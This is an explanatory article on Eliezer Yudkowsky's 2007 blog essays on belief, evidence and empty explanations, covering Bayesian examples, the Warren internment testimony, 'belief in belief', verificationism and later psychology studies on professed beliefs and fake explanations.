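# Yudkowsky's 2007 Overcoming Bias posts: "Map and Territory" and "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions"

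## The 2007 posts and the idea of belief as a map

"Map and Territory" and "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions" are two collections of short essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning. Most of the essays first appeared in 2007 as posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. In them, Yudkowsky considers what makes a belief or an explanation informative about the world, an old question in the theory of knowledge. He compares a belief to a map, which is good to the extent that it matches the territory and will match only by luck unless the territory helped shape it. From this he argues that a belief should lead its holder to expect some experiences rather than others, that people often profess beliefs they do not hold in that sense, and that many popular explanations would fit any outcome equally well and so explain nothing. The posts became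 the opening part of his book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015).

### Yudkowsky and Overcoming Bias

In 2007 Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that he had co-founded in 2000 and that by then studied how to make advanced AI safe. Overcoming Bias was a group blog that began in late 2006, and he and the economist Robin Hanson were its main writers. In *Overcoming Bias Summaries*, Zahra (2009) set out to summarize each of Yudkowsky's posts in a sentence and suggested that someone do the same for the other posters, starting with Hanson.

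The introduction to the 2015 book, on the site Read the Sequences, defines a cognitive bias as a systematic way in which people's innate patterns of thought fall short of truth or of some other goal. Richard Hammer, commenting on Econlib in August 2007, objected to the blog's name because a bias is only a predisposition, often a necessary one, and Hanson used the word as if it meant error. Another comment on Econlib defended the project on the grounds that people's beliefs contain many errors, that some of those errors come from stable general tendencies, and that correcting a general tendency often takes less effort than finding each mistake separately.

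Yudkowsky gave a similar reason for studying everyday reasoning, though he didn't mention AI. In *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes the human brain as a flawed lens that can learn about its flaws and correct for them. As an example, he recalls asking in an online philosophy chatroom whether people expected a nuclear war within 20 years. One person expected none for 100 years because nobody in a position to start one was interested at the time. When Yudkowsky asked why that should hold for a century, the person answered, "Pure hope." Yudkowsky points out that such hope would be just as strong in a world heading for war as in a world at peace, so it is not evidence of which world one is in. Someone who notices that hope has influenced a forecast can correct for it.

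### The dates and the two compilations

Yudkowsky published 36 posts in the 37 days from 28 July 2007, when "Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)" came out, to 2 September. Bensinger, in *Original Sequences*, lists 29 posts under the title "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions". The usual dates for the series, 28 July to 11 September 2007, fit all but the last two, "Truly Part of You" from November 2007 and "Chaotic Inversion" from November 2008. The posts were grouped into series afterwards. Of the 36, 25 went into "Mysterious Answers", while others, such as "The Importance of Saying 'Oops'", went into a series on changing one's mind. "The Sequences" is the common name for all of Yudkowsky's blog essays of 2006 to 2009, though only about half of them belonged to a named series.

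"Map and Territory" has meant two things. At first it was a list of nine pieces, none from the summer run. Two were essays on Yudkowsky's website, "The Simple Truth" and "An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem". "Why Truth? And..." dates from November 2006 and "What Do We Mean By 'Rationality'?" from March 2009. The other five came out in late September 2007, so Yudkowsky published his account of what evidence is some weeks after the posts that rely on it.

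Since 2015, "Map and Territory" has been the name of the first volume of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which Bensinger and Elo, in *Map and Territory (Sequence)*, describe as an edited and expanded version of the blog posts. The contents page in Read the Sequences' *Map and Territory* lists 45 essays in four series, "Predictably Wrong", "Fake Beliefs", "Noticing Confusion" and "Mysterious Answers", followed by "The Simple Truth". The last series, "Mysterious Answers", is shorter than it was and keeps 15 of the old 29 posts. Six moved to "Fake Beliefs" and five to "Noticing Confusion", and the volume omits three, including "Chaotic Inversion".

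The wording changed as well, so the same title can refer to two different texts. In 2011 readers reread the old posts in order, and their "SEQ RERUN" of *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* summarises an example in which a professor calls the invented novelist Wulky Wilkinsen "post-utopian". In the current text of *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* the same novelist is "retropositional". Another revision fixed an error in "Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence", which in 2007 used the letter E for an observation of sabotage and, a few lines later, for the lack of sabotage. A reader pointed this out in the rerun of that post, and the current text has separate symbols.

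### Map and territory

Yudkowsky's fullest account of the map idea is a fable, *The Simple Truth*, which the site Read the Sequences hosts in its book version. A shepherd has to get all his sheep into the fold before night, but he cannot tell when to stop searching the fields. When he stops early, he finds a dead sheep the next morning about one time in ten. Divination sticks don't help, and neither does searching carefully for reasons to believe that the sheep are all home. Then he nails a bucket beside the gate, drops in a pebble for every sheep that goes out and removes one for every sheep that comes back. From then on, he can stop searching when the bucket is empty, because no sheep are left in the pastures.

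The bucket is the map and the pasture is the territory. The bucket works only while sheep, and nothing else, move the pebbles. When the shepherd forgets to empty it in the morning, or tosses in a few extra pebbles to amuse himself, he spends the evening looking for sheep that do not exist. A visitor called Mark has his own bucket with a different pebble level, so he thinks the level is a matter of opinion. He also has a family of buckets that agree with one another, and he proposes that this agreement gives buckets their power. Yudkowsky is making fun of coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together. Mark's buckets agree, but no sheep has ever moved a pebble in them. The shepherd attributes the match between his bucket and the pasture to "reality controlling my beliefs, not the other way around," since adding a pebble does not produce another sheep.

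Mark then asks what "reality" adds if every statement about reality is one more belief. The shepherd answers that he sometimes strongly expects one thing and another happens, so he needs one word for whatever produces his predictions and a different word for whatever produces the results. Mark insists that only beliefs exist. The shepherd replies that by that reasoning there is no food, only mouths, because everything anyone eats has to go into a mouth.

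The reply exposes a bad inference, but it does not answer a more careful opponent who accepts that the world exists and doubts only that anyone can compare a belief with it except through other beliefs. Mark does not take this position; he ends by stepping off a cliff to prove that belief alters reality. Yudkowsky wants to "restore a naive view of truth" so that people can return to their original argument, and he does not claim to settle the philosophy of truth. Readers have since disagreed about whether he holds a correspondence theory, in which truth means matching the facts, or is only describing how beliefs come to be right.

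*The Lens That Sees Its Flaws* extends the map metaphor to the mapmaker. Mice can see, but they do not know that they have visual cortexes, so unlike people they cannot correct for optical illusions. A commenter objected that the argument is circular, because Yudkowsky rests rationality on a story about photons and retinas that people know only through reasoning, and that minds in a vat could reason just as well. Yudkowsky answered that seeing already yields reliable beliefs in creatures that never reflect on it, and that deliberate correction builds on this. His answer explains how the process gets started but gives a determined sceptic no reason to trust it. Another commenter suggested that the lens may see only parts of itself and some of its flaws. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim, since he calls the corrected lens more powerful, not perfect.

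### Evidence

If a map is good only when the territory shapes it, then evidence is whatever carries that influence from the territory to the map. Read the Sequences' *What Is Evidence?* gives the book version of Yudkowsky's definition, in which evidence is an event "entangled, by links of cause and effect," with the thing one wants to know about. Light strikes an untied shoelace, some of it enters the eye, nerves fire, and a belief about the shoelace results. The event must also turn out differently depending on what is true. A machine that beeps when someone enters the winning lottery numbers is useless if it also beeps for losing ones. Photographic film exposed to light from the shoelace can be evidence, but a rock in the same light can't, because it ends up much the same whether the lace is tied or loose.

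Yudkowsky concludes that a belief is blind if it would stay the same whatever its holder saw, just as a retina would be blind if it ended up in the same state whatever light fell on it. He also argues that well-founded beliefs should be contagious, because if one person's belief tracks the facts, that person's honest report is evidence for the next person. He finds it suspicious when people claim to believe for private reasons that they cannot pass on. The argument depends heavily on a condition he states briefly, that people are honest and believe each other to be honest, since a witness whom nobody trusts may have excellent evidence and still convince no one.

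How much an observation should change a belief depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The lottery machine has a ratio of 1, so it should not change the belief.

Suppose someone puts the probability that a neighbour is home at 0.40. If the neighbour is home, there is a 90% chance of a light in the window. If not, there is a 30% chance, because the neighbour sometimes leaves a lamp on. A light has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.30 = 3. The starting odds are 0.40 to 0.60, or 2 to 3. Multiplying by 3 makes them 6 to 3, which is a probability of 0.67. A dark window has a 10% chance if the neighbour is home and a 70% chance otherwise, so its likelihood ratio is 1/7. It lowers the starting odds to 2 to 21, which is a probability of 0.09.

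### Two results

In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that failing to observe something that would have supported a claim is evidence against the claim. For example, if seeing a light in a window would raise the probability that someone is home, then seeing a dark window must lower it. The probability before looking is a weighted average of the two possible probabilities after looking, so if one is higher than it, the other must be lower.

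Absence is often weak evidence, though. Suppose the prior is still 0.40, but the observation occurs only 2% of the time if the hypothesis is true and never if it is false. Making the observation would prove the hypothesis, while failing to make it lowers the probability only from 0.40 to 0.395. Yudkowsky gives the example of gaps in the fossil record. Fossils form so rarely that a missing one is hardly evidence against a species' proposed ancestry, especially when many other fossils support it.

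It also matters whether anybody looked. *Zvi's Law of No Evidence* (2021), a LessWrong post named after the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, uses the example "There is no evidence of Bigfoot". If explorers searched and found nothing, that is evidence against Bigfoot. If nobody searched, the lack of evidence was equally likely whether or not Bigfoot exists, so it is evidence of nothing. In *Absence of Evidence*, Downey defines evidence by the same comparison of likelihoods, but writes that absence of evidence is "very often" evidence of absence, where Yudkowsky writes "always". Yudkowsky's version is correct under his own condition, that the observation either occurs or does not and would have counted in favour of the claim if it had. In conversation, people also say "no evidence" when nobody has searched, so Downey's wording is safer.

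The second result is more general. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives it in two lines, writing P(H|E) for the probability of hypothesis H given observation E, and ¬E for the case where E does not occur:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and ¬E)

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|¬E) × P(¬E)

The right-hand side of the second line is the average of the possible later probabilities, each weighted by its chance of occurring. In the example, the overall chance of a light is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.54, and the chance of a dark window is 0.46. The average is 0.54 × 0.67 + 0.46 × 0.09, which is 0.40 again. The name is Yudkowsky's, but the mathematics is standard. The LessWrong reference entry, also called *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, lists "law of total expectation" as another name for it.

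Nobody can reasonably expect, before looking, that the evidence will on balance favour their theory. A confident person will usually see what they predicted, but each success raises their confidence only a little, while a failure lowers it a lot. Suppose a theory has a probability of 0.95, and an observation is 99% likely if the theory is true and 50% likely if it is false. Seeing the observation raises the theory's probability to 0.97, and failing to see it lowers the probability to 0.28. Yudkowsky therefore writes that one can seek evidence to test a theory but never to confirm it.

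Looking is still useful. In the neighbour example, if the neighbour is home, looking raises the probability of "home" from 0.40 to 0.61 on average. If the neighbour is out, it raises the probability of "out" from 0.60 to 0.74 on average. The observer can therefore expect looking to bring their estimate closer to the truth, even though they can't tell beforehand whether that means raising or lowering it.

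People who work with these rules every day still make mistakes with the theorem. *A Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, asked readers about an unknown chance, such as a coin's rate of heads. The prior was a broad hump centred on one half, and readers had to give the expected posterior distribution after two future observations. By the theorem, the answer is the prior itself. The post reports that most fellow Bayesians got this wrong, and that a typical wrong answer was a narrower hump. The theorem also describes what consistent probabilities require, which is not always what people do. Someone may know that a moving speech will sway them. The theorem implies that they should take the speech's reasons into account now if those reasons will be good, and otherwise resist being swayed.

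### The Warren case

Yudkowsky's main example of someone breaking the rule comes from Robyn Dawes's book *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World*. On 21 February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, testified in San Francisco at a congressional hearing that preceded the internment of Japanese Americans. (Dawes and Yudkowsky both call him governor, but he didn't take that office until 1943.) A questioner remarked that Japanese Americans had so far committed no sabotage. Warren replied that the absence of sabotage was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", and that it convinced him an attack was coming, timed like Pearl Harbor.

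The revised text of *Absence of Evidence* compares the hypothesis that a fifth column (a group of secret enemy supporters) exists with the hypothesis that none does. A fifth column might stay quiet for a while, but Yudkowsky argues that quiet is more likely if none exists, so it counts as evidence against one.

Readers began objecting within the hour. The theorem guarantees only that sabotage and the absence of sabotage cannot both be evidence for the same hypothesis. Which hypothesis the absence supports depends on the alternatives, and several commenters noticed a third possibility, that scattered individuals might commit sabotage without any organisation. The figures below are invented to illustrate this case.

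| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of no sabotage so far | After no sabotage | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intends sabotage | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Scattered individuals, no organisation | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| An organised group, waiting | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

On these numbers, the absence of sabotage supports an organised fifth column, and Warren's inference is valid. A commenter in the 2011 rerun instead distinguished between an active fifth column, a secretive one and none. In that version, the absence of sabotage makes an active fifth column less likely and raises the probabilities of the other two in the same proportion, so which of those two is more likely still depends on how plausible each was beforehand.

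The table shows that Warren's reasoning could be valid, depending on what else he knew, although one reply in the August 2007 thread held that it was invalid regardless. But anyone who treats the absence of sabotage as a sign of organisation has to accept that a few small acts of sabotage would have been evidence against it. In the table's example, they would have cut the probability of an organised group from 0.40 to 0.09. The commenter who defended Warren most carefully doubted that he or anyone else in power would have taken sabotage that way, and wished that someone at the hearing had asked Warren what he would accept as evidence that no fifth column existed.

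Nobody asked Warren what he would have concluded if there had been sabotage, so his answer is unknown. Yudkowsky's second example covers both outcomes. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described in 1631 how the courts treated them. The courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and also a virtuous one, because witches pretend to be virtuous. They found the accused guilty whether she was afraid or calm in prison. Spee had seen enough trials to know how the courts treated both kinds of evidence, and no choice of hypotheses makes their inferences consistent.

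## Beliefs that predict and beliefs that are only professed

Spee's judges could read any behaviour as a sign of guilt, so believing that a prisoner was a witch gave them no idea how she would behave. Yudkowsky's *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* explains how to notice such beliefs in oneself. He starts with the old puzzle about a tree that falls in a forest where nobody hears it. One person says it makes a sound, because it makes the air vibrate. Another says it doesn't, because no auditory processing takes place in any brain. Both expect a recorder left beside the tree to play back the same crash, and a device that measures brain activity to show the same trace, so they disagree only about how to use the word "sound".

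Next he imagines standing on the roof of a building about 120 metres tall, beside a clock with a ticking second hand, and dropping a bowling ball when the hand is on the 12. The ball takes √(2 × 120 / 9.8) = 4.9 seconds to fall, and the sound of the crash takes another 120 / 343 = 0.35 seconds to come back up. Air resistance adds perhaps a tenth of a second. The crash is heard between the fifth and sixth ticks, while the hand still points at the 1, as Yudkowsky says.

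The height of the building and the strength of gravity are not experiences, but the prediction requires beliefs about both. Yudkowsky uses the example to reject the view that only anticipations of experience count as legitimate beliefs. Nobody sees the atoms in a brick, and people infer even the floor under their feet from the light it reflects. He asks only that beliefs about unseen things eventually help to predict something.

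Yudkowsky illustrates a belief that predicts nothing with an invented piece of literary theory. A student learns that the novelist Wulky Wilkinsen is "retropositional", which shows in the "alienated resublimation" of his books. Nobody can explain either term except by saying that it goes with the other. The student can pass a quiz but has no idea what to expect from the novels. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs "floating", because they connect to one another but not to any anticipated experience. To find them, he recommends asking which experiences a belief rules out. If it rules out none, then by conservation of expected evidence, no evidence can support it.

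The example is a little unfair to literary critics. *I dislike the “post utopian” example, and here's why*, a LessWrong post that uses the theory's original name, compares the label to a musical genre. Many listeners can recognise dubstep without being able to define it. The post proposes giving several professors the same new short stories and checking whether they agree on which ones fit the label. If they do, the label describes something in the stories, even if the professors explain it badly. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had already given the best defence of the example, which is that it concerns the student. A sentence can be floating for a student who has only memorised it, even if it is informative to a professor who has read the books.

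### Is this verificationism?

An early commenter thought that Yudkowsky had restated verificationism, the view that a statement has no factual meaning if no experience could bear on it. The logical positivists, a movement that grew out of Vienna in the 1920s, made this view famous. John Norton's *Logical positivism* describes its most extreme form, in which a statement had meaning only if it directly expressed experiences or followed from them. Norton adds that Rudolf Carnap, a leading positivist, retreated from that position within a decade. The commenter's main worry was that verificationism conflicts with scientific realism, the view that science discovers how the world is as well as predicting data.

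Yudkowsky replied that he holds a correspondence theory of truth. He wrote that there are many true beliefs for which he has no evidence, but he cannot pick them out because false beliefs without evidence vastly outnumber them. Years later a reader objected that every false statement has a true negation, so half of all statements should be true. Another reader answered that the negations contain very little information. "There is exactly one god, who likes incense and choral music" has a huge number of equally specific rivals, and at most one of them is right. Its negation is probably true but doesn't help anyone predict what will happen. On this reading, the rent rule is about which beliefs deserve confidence, and a sentence can fail it and still be meaningful.

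Yudkowsky defended the distinction in a 2008 post, *Belief in the Implied Invisible*. He imagines sending a photon, a particle of light, into the void between galaxy clusters. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, nothing that happens to the photon after a certain time can ever affect the sender. He argues that the photon still exists then, because the laws of physics that predict what people do observe also imply that it keeps going. Making it vanish would take an additional law.

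Yudkowsky measures simplicity by the length of the laws and ignores the number of things that obey them. If a set of laws takes 100 bits to write down, it has about 2¹⁰⁰ rivals of the same length, so it starts with a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and needs about 100 bits of evidence. A billion extra galaxies obeying the same laws don't increase the evidence needed. A special rule about photons nobody can see does increase it, and so would a claim that a monster ate one of those photons. The laws are worth believing because they predict what we observe, and they imply that the unseen photons exist.

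In "No Logical Positivist I", from August 2008, Yudkowsky considers the claim that a chocolate cake briefly formed in the centre of the Sun and then dissolved. Nobody can test this, but he considers it meaningful because it combines familiar ideas, and almost certainly false because nothing supports the combination. Commenters on the post objected that the logical positivists would also have called the claim meaningful, because they accepted statements built logically from verifiable parts. Moritz Schlick, who founded the Vienna group, was especially permissive. In a 1936 article, reprinted in part in the anthology *Logical Positivism*, he required only that verification be logically possible, even if nobody could carry it out. Yudkowsky's examples therefore count against strict verificationism but hardly against Schlick's version.

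The strict version still has defenders. *This Territory Does Not Exist*, a LessWrong post from August 2020, grants that it would be silly to think the photon disappears, but argues that "the photon exists" and "the photon doesn't exist" are both meaningless because neither changes what anyone should expect. A physicist can use equations that contain the photon without claiming that they describe a real world. The post treats this claim as an extra assumption, so Yudkowsky's own preference for simplicity seems to favour leaving it out.

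Yudkowsky has no complete answer to this. His argument shows that if the equations describe a world, the photon is still in it. A strict verificationist denies that they do, and the 2008 posts offer no definition of existence that such a person would accept. He came closer in 2012. *The Useful Idea of Truth* requires a meaningful belief to have a truth-condition, some way reality could be that would make it true or false. *The Fabric of Real Things* then suggests that a statement can be true or false if it concerns something we can reach by tracing causes and effects in either direction. Someone who saw a shipyard can trace causes from their eyes back to the shipyard, then effects forward to a ship that has since crossed the horizon. Several commenters objected that causation, like probability, may be only a tool for people with limited knowledge, in which case it can't settle what is real.

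The verificationist has more trouble with Yudkowsky's other example, a ship carrying colonists to a place so distant that no message could ever return. If it is meaningless to say that the colonists will exist once they are beyond contact, it is hard to see why anyone should pay to send them. The 2020 post calls this a tough question and predicts that the answer "adds up to normality", without showing how. It also notes that the difficulty extends to kindness close to home, since nobody can observe another person's inner experience.

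The colony ship is also a problem for Yudkowsky's slogan. He ends *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* by telling readers not to ask what to believe but what to anticipate. The ship's funders will never experience anything different if the colonists survive, yet their decision to fund it depends on believing that the colonists will survive. The slogan is good advice for most arguments, but taken literally it leaves out a belief Yudkowsky himself considers important.

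Commenters also disagreed about whether pure mathematics predicts anything. One argued that all of it does, since a theorem tells you what to expect wherever its assumptions hold. A sceptic answered that every belief would pass this test. Another reader gave the example of the theorem that every positive whole number is the sum of four squares, which leads one to expect a proof that anyone can check. The sceptic replied that astrology leads one to expect astrology articles. But an article only repeats the claim, while a reader who works through a proof can find a mistake in it, so the mathematical belief makes a prediction that could fail.

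### Beliefs that pay in other ways

Some readers asked why beliefs should have to make predictions. A belief can comfort people, win them friends or give them the confidence to attempt something hard. The best reply, which Yudkowsky made in "Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)" in September 2007, is that whether these benefits are worth having is itself a question of fact. A man who believes that a lump is harmless sleeps better, but he should want that sleep only if the lump really is harmless. People can't judge whether a false belief is worth holding without first finding out the truth, and once they know the truth, they can no longer hold the false belief innocently.

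This is a strong reply to someone deciding whether to deceive themselves. It is weaker against a comforting belief that someone already holds and never acts on, such as a widow's belief that her husband is at peace. Her comfort is not evidence that the belief is true, but she may not have offered it as evidence.

### Belief in belief

People who want the benefits of a belief may also fail to acquire it. In *Belief in Belief*, published a day after the post on rent, Yudkowsky retells a parable by the astronomer Carl Sagan. A man says there is a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, he says it is invisible. They offer to listen for its breathing, and he says it is inaudible. They suggest throwing flour into the air to reveal its outline, and he immediately says flour passes through it.

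Sagan used the dragon story to show how a poor hypothesis avoids refutation. Yudkowsky points out that the man who claims to have a dragon in his garage makes each excuse before anyone runs the test, so he must already know how the test will come out. Some part of his mind accurately models the garage as having no dragon, and that model controls what he expects to see.

Excuses made in advance don't prove that a belief is only professed, though. A physicist will also predict that neutrinos, which pass through almost everything, won't disturb a cloud of flour. But the physicist can name a test that would detect them, such as watching for faint flashes in a huge underground tank of water. The man who claims to have a dragon has an excuse for every test and can't name one that would succeed.

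Yudkowsky takes the phrase "belief in belief" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed in *Breaking the Spell* (2006) that when something is hard to believe, it is often easier to believe that one ought to believe it. Yudkowsky thinks this is the right idea but too simple as psychology. Hardly anyone can consciously think "I don't believe this, but I should", because the supposed virtue lies in believing. He therefore broadens both "belief" and "belief in belief" to include unspoken states. The man who claims to have a dragon in his garage expects the garage to be empty, though he never puts this into words, and he flinches from the thought of admitting it. Someone who both believed in the dragon and thought it good to believe would be much more willing to let visitors test for it.

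The wider version is more realistic but harder to test, since an observer can read a flinch into almost any excuse. Yudkowsky's next example, in "Bayesian Judo" (31 July 2007), shows the problem. He describes a man at a dinner party who said that artificial intelligence was impossible because only God can make a soul. Yudkowsky asked whether building an AI would prove the man's religion false, and the man said he had meant only that a machine couldn't have emotions like ours. When Yudkowsky asked about a machine that began, without a script, to talk about an emotional life like ours, the man suggested that they agree to disagree. He may have been protecting a belief he didn't really hold, or he may have overstated his view and then corrected it.

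### Professing, cheering, attire and applause

Yudkowsky calls a belief "proper" if it controls what its holder anticipates, whether or not it is true. A mother who expects prayer to cure her sick baby has a proper belief. Over the following weeks he described several things people say without having a proper belief.

Professing is saying a sentence because the occasion requires it. Yudkowsky again borrows from Dennett, who suggested studying much religious belief as religious profession. An alien anthropologist who found a whole class asserting that Wulky Wilkinsen was retropositional might usefully ask why they all write this on quizzes. Yudkowsky thinks Dennett is slightly too cynical, because most people who say a creed aloud feel obliged to say it to themselves too.

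Yudkowsky's example of cheering is a pagan speaker on a panel about science and religion. She explained at length that a primordial cow had licked a god into existence, and that the god's descendants made the Earth from a giant's corpse. She clearly knew enough science to see how this sounded. According to *Rationality*, a set of summaries of the 2015 book, she didn't seem to need validation, as someone who believes in belief might, and she didn't try to appear to take her religion seriously. He concluded that she was cheering for her religion, as a football fan does with a banner.

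Belief as attire, Hanson's metaphor, marks someone as a member of a group. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans called the hijackers cowards. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that the hijackers had seen themselves as heroes, but an American who said so, even just to describe their psychology, would sound like a supporter. In his view, people can be passionate about claims they don't anticipate coming true because belonging to a group stirs real feeling. A sentence can easily be both attire and cheering.

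An applause light is a phrase that wins approval without proposing anything. At a 2007 conference, Yudkowsky heard a speaker call for the democratic, international development of AI. He asked how competing interest groups would settle their conflicts, and the speaker didn't know. Yudkowsky tests such sentences by reversing them. "We should not balance the risks and opportunities of AI" sounds absurd, so the original probably gives the audience no information. He allows that such a sentence can usefully introduce a topic if specifics follow.

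### Evidence about professed beliefs

These categories come from anecdotes, but philosophers and political scientists have studied the same question more systematically. In *Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief* (2014), the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argued that factual belief and what he calls religious credence are different attitudes. In his account, factual beliefs guide people in every setting and change in response to evidence, while religious credence is closer to make-believe, becoming active in particular settings and largely resisting evidence. He draws in part on a study in rural Madagascar, in which Rita Astuti and Paul Harris (2008) asked people what continues after death. People were more likely to say that some mental processes continue if they had heard a story about ancestral rites than if they had heard one about a corpse.

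Neil Levy, another philosopher, replied in *Religious Beliefs Are Factual Beliefs* (2017) that people also apply ordinary beliefs in some settings and not others when the content is counterintuitive. For example, someone who has studied physics may still fall back on everyday ideas about motion. On this view, a believer can sincerely accept a doctrine but fail to apply it because it is hard to keep in mind. Van Leeuwen answered the same year that believers are more like children at play, who move easily between the game and the real world, than like physicists.

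Van Leeuwen, Kara Weisman and Tanya Luhrmann (2021) found that people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu tended to use their word for "believe" with religious claims and their word for "think" with ordinary facts. That fits Van Leeuwen's theory, but people might also choose "believe" because religious claims are more disputed. If Levy's explanation is right, the person in the dragon story could say one thing and expect another without pretending.

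Politics allows a cleaner test, because researchers can ask about something everyone can see. In *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018), Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks surveyed 1,388 American adults just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, when the size of the crowd was in dispute. They showed respondents two unlabelled photographs, one of Trump's inauguration crowd and one of Barack Obama's visibly larger crowd in 2009. They asked half the respondents which photograph came from which event, and 41% of Trump voters got it wrong, against 8% of Hillary Clinton's voters. Many of those mistakes could have been honest. They asked the other half only which photograph showed more people, and 15% of Trump voters chose the emptier one, against 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of people who hadn't voted.

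Carelessness can't easily explain the gap between 15% and 3%, so roughly one Trump voter in eight seems to have been cheering. Most Trump voters (85%) gave the right answer, even though it embarrassed their side.

Other researchers have looked for cheering in claims that matter more, with mixed results. John Bullock and colleagues (2015) found that small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions by more than half, although some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Adam Berinsky (2018) tried in several experiments to discourage insincere answers about whether Obama was a Muslim and whether officials knew of the 2001 attacks in advance, and found very little cheering. Matthew Graham and Omer Yair (2024) reached a similar conclusion about Republicans who said that fraud had decided the 2020 election. Cheering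 may have been more common with the photographs because people could see the right answer, whereas they can be sincerely wrong about election fraud or a president's religion.

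## Explanations that explain nothing

An explanation can be as empty as a floating belief, and the emptiness is harder to notice because the explanation satisfies curiosity. In *Fake Explanations*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a physics class in which a square metal plate stands next to a hot radiator. The instructor turns the plate around before the students come in, so when they touch it, the side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. Asked why, some students suggest air currents and others strange metals. None of them admits to not knowing, and Yudkowsky imagines one stammering, "Eh, maybe because of the heat conduction and so?"

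The story comes from Joachim Verhagen's online collection of science jokes, so it illustrates a mistake but isn't evidence that real students make it. Heat conduction normally makes the near side warmer. A student who would also have said "heat conduction" if the near side had been warmer has an explanation that fits both results equally well. Accepting it makes neither result more likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and touching the plate doesn't change any probabilities. Yudkowsky says "because of magic" would have been just as informative.

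A student who applied the physics could have worked out that the instructor had probably turned the plate. Suppose she first gives this a 2% chance, and that the far side has a 95% chance of being warm if he turned the plate and a 1% chance if he didn't. When she feels that it is warm, the likelihood ratio of 95 raises the odds that he turned it from 1:49 to 95:49, a probability of about 66%. She suspects the trick only because her theory led her to expect a cool far side.

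Yudkowsky had made a similar point earlier that August in "Your Strength as a Rationalist". Someone in a chatroom said that a friend with chest pains had called an ambulance, but the paramedics had told him it was nothing and left. This puzzled Yudkowsky, who believed that ambulance crews took everyone with such symptoms to hospital, but he explained it away by assuming that the paramedics must have been sure. He later learned that the friend had made the story up. He concluded that a rationalist's strength is to be more confused by fiction than by reality, and that he should have trusted his confusion.

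In "Guessing the Teacher's Password", Yudkowsky describes a pupil who answers "waves" when a teacher asks what light is made of, and gets a gold star. The pupil has only learned which word the teacher wants, while a physicist who says "waves" has in mind an equation that predicts how light will behave.

Several commenters on "Fake Explanations" defended the students. They argued that guessing is sensible when "I don't know" earns no marks, and that heat conduction is a real mechanism that plays a part in the true answer. One added that trickery is also a guess that can explain anything. That isn't true of this trick. A turned plate will soon be warmest near the radiator again, so the students could have waited to see. The rest of the defence seems fair, but it puts the blame on the marking.

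Another commenter described a marking scheme that rewards honesty about uncertainty. Students divide 100% among the possible answers. Their score is the logarithm of the share they put on the right answer, adjusted so that an even split scores zero. With four options and logarithms to base 2, a student who put 70% on the right answer gets log₂(0.70 / 0.25) = 1.49 points, and one who put 10% on it loses 1.32.

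### Irrelevant neuroscience

Yudkowsky thought the students' deeper error was believing they were doing physics because they were using its vocabulary. Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) tested something close to this. They took 18 findings from psychology and wrote good and bad explanations of each. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants read versions which added, without helping to explain the finding, that brain scans pointed to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge.

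Participants rated the explanations from −3 to 3. Among 81 people without training in the field, adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the average rating of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16, but good ones only from 0.86 to 0.90. It also raised the ratings that 22 students on a neuroscience course gave to bad explanations. It didn't raise the ratings of 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with it added.

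Later studies mostly support a small effect. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople. In the paper's own online study of 430 people, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise. In its classroom experiment, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the finding about known facts between 2008 and 2022, on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation scored lower with neuroscience (0.28) than without it (0.83), while the bad one scored slightly higher with it (0.07) than without it (−0.04).

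Jargon from other sciences may not make explanations any more satisfying. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, tested additions such as irrelevant chemistry in explanations of biology. They found no effect in three preregistered experiments, even though their materials were similar or identical to those of an earlier study that had found one.

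Another result from Väth and colleagues may be better evidence for Yudkowsky. On the scale from −3 to 3, their online participants rated good explanations 0.89 on average and bad ones 0.20, although the bad ones explained nothing. Even some experts rated bad explanations 2 or 3. People seem to accept a restatement as an explanation fairly often, whether or not it uses scientific vocabulary.

### Counting the same evidence twice

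In *Fake Causality*, Yudkowsky (2007) tries to explain why a fake explanation feels like a real one. People think of causes as linked in chains, such as rain making the pavement wet and the wet pavement being slippery. They can reason along the chain in both directions, expecting a wet pavement when they hear rain and suspecting rain when they see a wet pavement. They make mistakes when they count a conclusion as support for the evidence that led to it.

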